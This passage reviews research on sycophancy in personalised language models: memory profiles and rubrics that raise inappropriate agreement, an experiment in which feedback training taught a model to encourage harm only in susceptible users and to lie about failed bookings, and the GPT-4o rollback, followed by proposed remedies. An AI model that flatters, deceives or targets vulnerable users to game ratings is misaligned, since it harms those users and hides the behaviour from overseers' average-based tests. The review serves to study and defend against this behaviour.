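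A written rubric can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter generator on rubrics that emphasised the value and on rubrics that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the generators trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites, and the gap had grown throughout training. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A personal rubric with a note that the user "values support" could easily have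 this fault.

### What happens when a model knows the user

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of sycophancy in models given real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then gave models either a student's whole conversation or a short memory profile extracted from it.

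Agreement sycophancy means flattering users or approving of what they did. Jain and colleagues adapted ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not hint that the user was at fault. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

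| Model | No context, % | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

Two models did not follow the pattern. GPT 5.1 was not significantly affected by either kind of context, so the effect isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout responded to the conversations but not to the profiles, perhaps because it was bad at extracting useful profiles. It also produced gibberish when given 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to leave out.

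Perspective sycophancy means explaining a subject from the user's point of view. The students rated how closely a model's explanations of political topics matched their own views, both when the model had their conversations as context and when it didn't. Context alone made no significant difference. But when the model had correctly guessed a student's politics, the explanations matched better, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some people might call this good personalisation, and it is easier to defend than agreeing with someone who behaved badly.

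The study could not show why memory profiles had such a large effect. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may have mattered more than their content. Unrelated conversations also raised agreement in three models, by 5 to 15 points. Jain and colleagues did not give a model another student's profile, which would have shown whether the profile had to be the student's own.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues included that comparison. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic users. Each message contained a claim already labelled for validity, so a model was not penalised for agreeing when the user was right. Fourteen models answered each message with different material placed before it. When nothing was placed before the message, they agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time.

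| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, points |
|---|---|
| User's own profile | +7.0 |
| Profile of a very different user | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Long conversation about science and mathematics | −1.5 |
| User's own long conversation | +1.7 |
| A very different user's long conversation | +2.2 |
| User's own profile, then the science conversation | +2.4 |

The user's own profile increased agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A stranger's profile had almost no effect, so neither the extra text nor the mere presence of a profile explains the increase. A stranger's conversations, however, raised agreement at least as much as the user's own, so personal chat apparently makes models agree more regardless of whom it is about.

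This separates the effect of a matching profile from the effects of length and personal conversation, which Jain and colleagues could not do. But the researchers wrote each message to suit a particular synthetic user, so the matching profile was also more relevant to the question. The synthetic users stated their tastes more clearly than real people do, which probably exaggerates the effect. All the models ran with reasoning turned off.

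Both studies put the user context in the generator's prompt, and neither used a personal judge to train a model. If a judge reads the same profile and becomes more lenient towards answers that agree with the user, training on its judgments would make the fault permanent. That seems likely, but neither study tested it.

### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that did train on users' reactions. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the Llama model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on these ratings.

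In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some approved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. This happened even when the descriptions of these users didn't call them gullible.

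An average over all users can hide such behavior. A model that harms every susceptible user and nobody else has an overall harm rate of only 2% if 2% of users are susceptible. In this case, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. To detect it, a developer has to compare the answers that different kinds of user get to the same question.

In another setting, the generator got higher ratings by changing what users did. Undecided simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The generator learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting is unrealistic, since they built the link between harm and satisfaction into it, but it shows that ordinary training will teach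 a generator to exploit such a link where one exists.

These experiments used one generator for all users, and it learned to treat people differently based on the text it was given about them. Williams and colleagues expect that separate weights for each user would make the problem worse, but they did not test this. The model is small and old by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the training incentive than about how current models behave.

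### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

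User ratings were therefore one of several possible causes. OpenAI wrote that the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' reactions.

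According to a *New York Times* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model but was overruled when tests showed that users kept coming back. If so, the company was closely following what users chose at the time.

Later research gives more reason to suspect memory than OpenAI's account did. GPT-4o was one of the 14 models that agreed more when given the user's own profile. But these experiments can't show how much memory or user ratings contributed to the update's effects. Measuring that would require training versions of the model with one change removed at a time.

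### Which preference should count

All this assumes people want something better than agreement. Consider a writer who enjoys praise but has told her assistant that she wants to improve and sell her stories. When the assistant offers her two comments on a draft, such as praise for the dialogue and a warning that the middle section drags, she nearly always picks the praise.

A writer's preference among comments on her story could mean the comment she chooses tonight, the one she would choose after thinking about her goal, or the one that leads to a better story. A judge trained on her choices would learn that she prefers praise, and more data would only strengthen that prediction. A generator that flatters her is gaming the judge only if the gold evaluator measures her considered choice or the quality of the resulting story, rather than what she chooses tonight.

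The argument for following her present choices is autonomy. She is an adult, and she may know that criticism makes her stop writing. If she is overridden, someone else decides what is good for her, in practice the developer or a model. Her considered choice is also hard to observe, so whoever overrides her has to guess it and can use the guess as an excuse. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative models reason before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harm as being for the user's own good.

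But her present choices are not a neutral standard either. She made her plan because she wanted to improve, so an assistant that ignores it puts her mood tonight ahead of her own goal. She may also lack information. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users were happy with a chatbot that falsely told them it had made their booking. And if the generator can influence what she chooses, her choices partly reflect its training. A year of constant praise might leave her less willing to hear criticism than she was at the start.

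Judging a story by whether a magazine accepts it also has problems. A magazine may reject a good story, and the writer may wait months for the decision. An assistant rewarded for acceptances might steer her towards less demanding magazines.

The objection from autonomy is strongest when someone else chooses the user's goal, so it is sensible to let her choose it. The assistant could ask in advance how much criticism she wants, when she has no flattering comment to choose, and follow her answer until she changes it. Her choices between comments could then settle matters of taste, such as length and tone. Whatever settings she chooses, the judge should not count a false statement as true.

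### Remedies

The simplest safeguard is a shared floor, meaning a minimum of accuracy and safety that an answer must meet before the personal score counts. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but didn't remove the harmful behavior. A floor therefore has some experimental support, but it can only stop harmful answers that its checker detects.

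A developer can also score correctness and personal taste separately and multiply the two scores, as VARL does with the scores from its verifier and discriminator. A false answer then scores zero, however much the user likes it. VARL's results support multiplying the scores for a discriminator, but not yet for a personal judge.

Shapira and colleagues derive a more targeted correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the first example above, where agreeing earned 0.1 too much, the penalty would be 0.1. Applying the correction depends on recognising when an answer endorses a false belief. This is feasible for many factual claims, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader matched people's judgments on about 92% of test items. But their method doesn't cover matters of taste or advice without a reference answer, such as whether the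 middle of a story drags.

Uncertainty estimates address overfitting, because a judge that has them can stay close to the shared judge until a user has made enough choices. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that, in shared reward models, a single fixed score is overconfident and invites over-optimisation. In personal judges, VRF's uncertainty estimates came with better predictions, but Lee and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy and not whether it could be gamed. Uncertainty estimates would not help the writer either, because the judge would predict correctly, and with high confidence, that she will pick the praise.

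Letting users read and correct their profiles would help when the judge has drawn a false conclusion about them. Jain and colleagues propose showing people their profile, marking which details shaped each answer, and letting them turn personalisation down, but they tested none of this. The evidence is better for leaving the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the models agreed inappropriately 7 points less often without the user's profile than with it. Letting users edit the profile does less to prevent sycophancy, since a user who likes agreement may leave that preference in place.

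Delayed feedback comes closest to measuring what the writer wants in the long run. The assistant could ask a month later which comments had helped. OpenAI gave a reason to try this in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But a later reward isn't automatically safer. In the smoking example, the later ratings taught the model to manipulate people. Delayed replies are also scarce, since someone who finishes one story a month would supply only twelve a year. These replies would probably be more useful as a gold evaluator than as a reward. Pooled over many users, they could show whether people who get personalised answers are still glad of them later.
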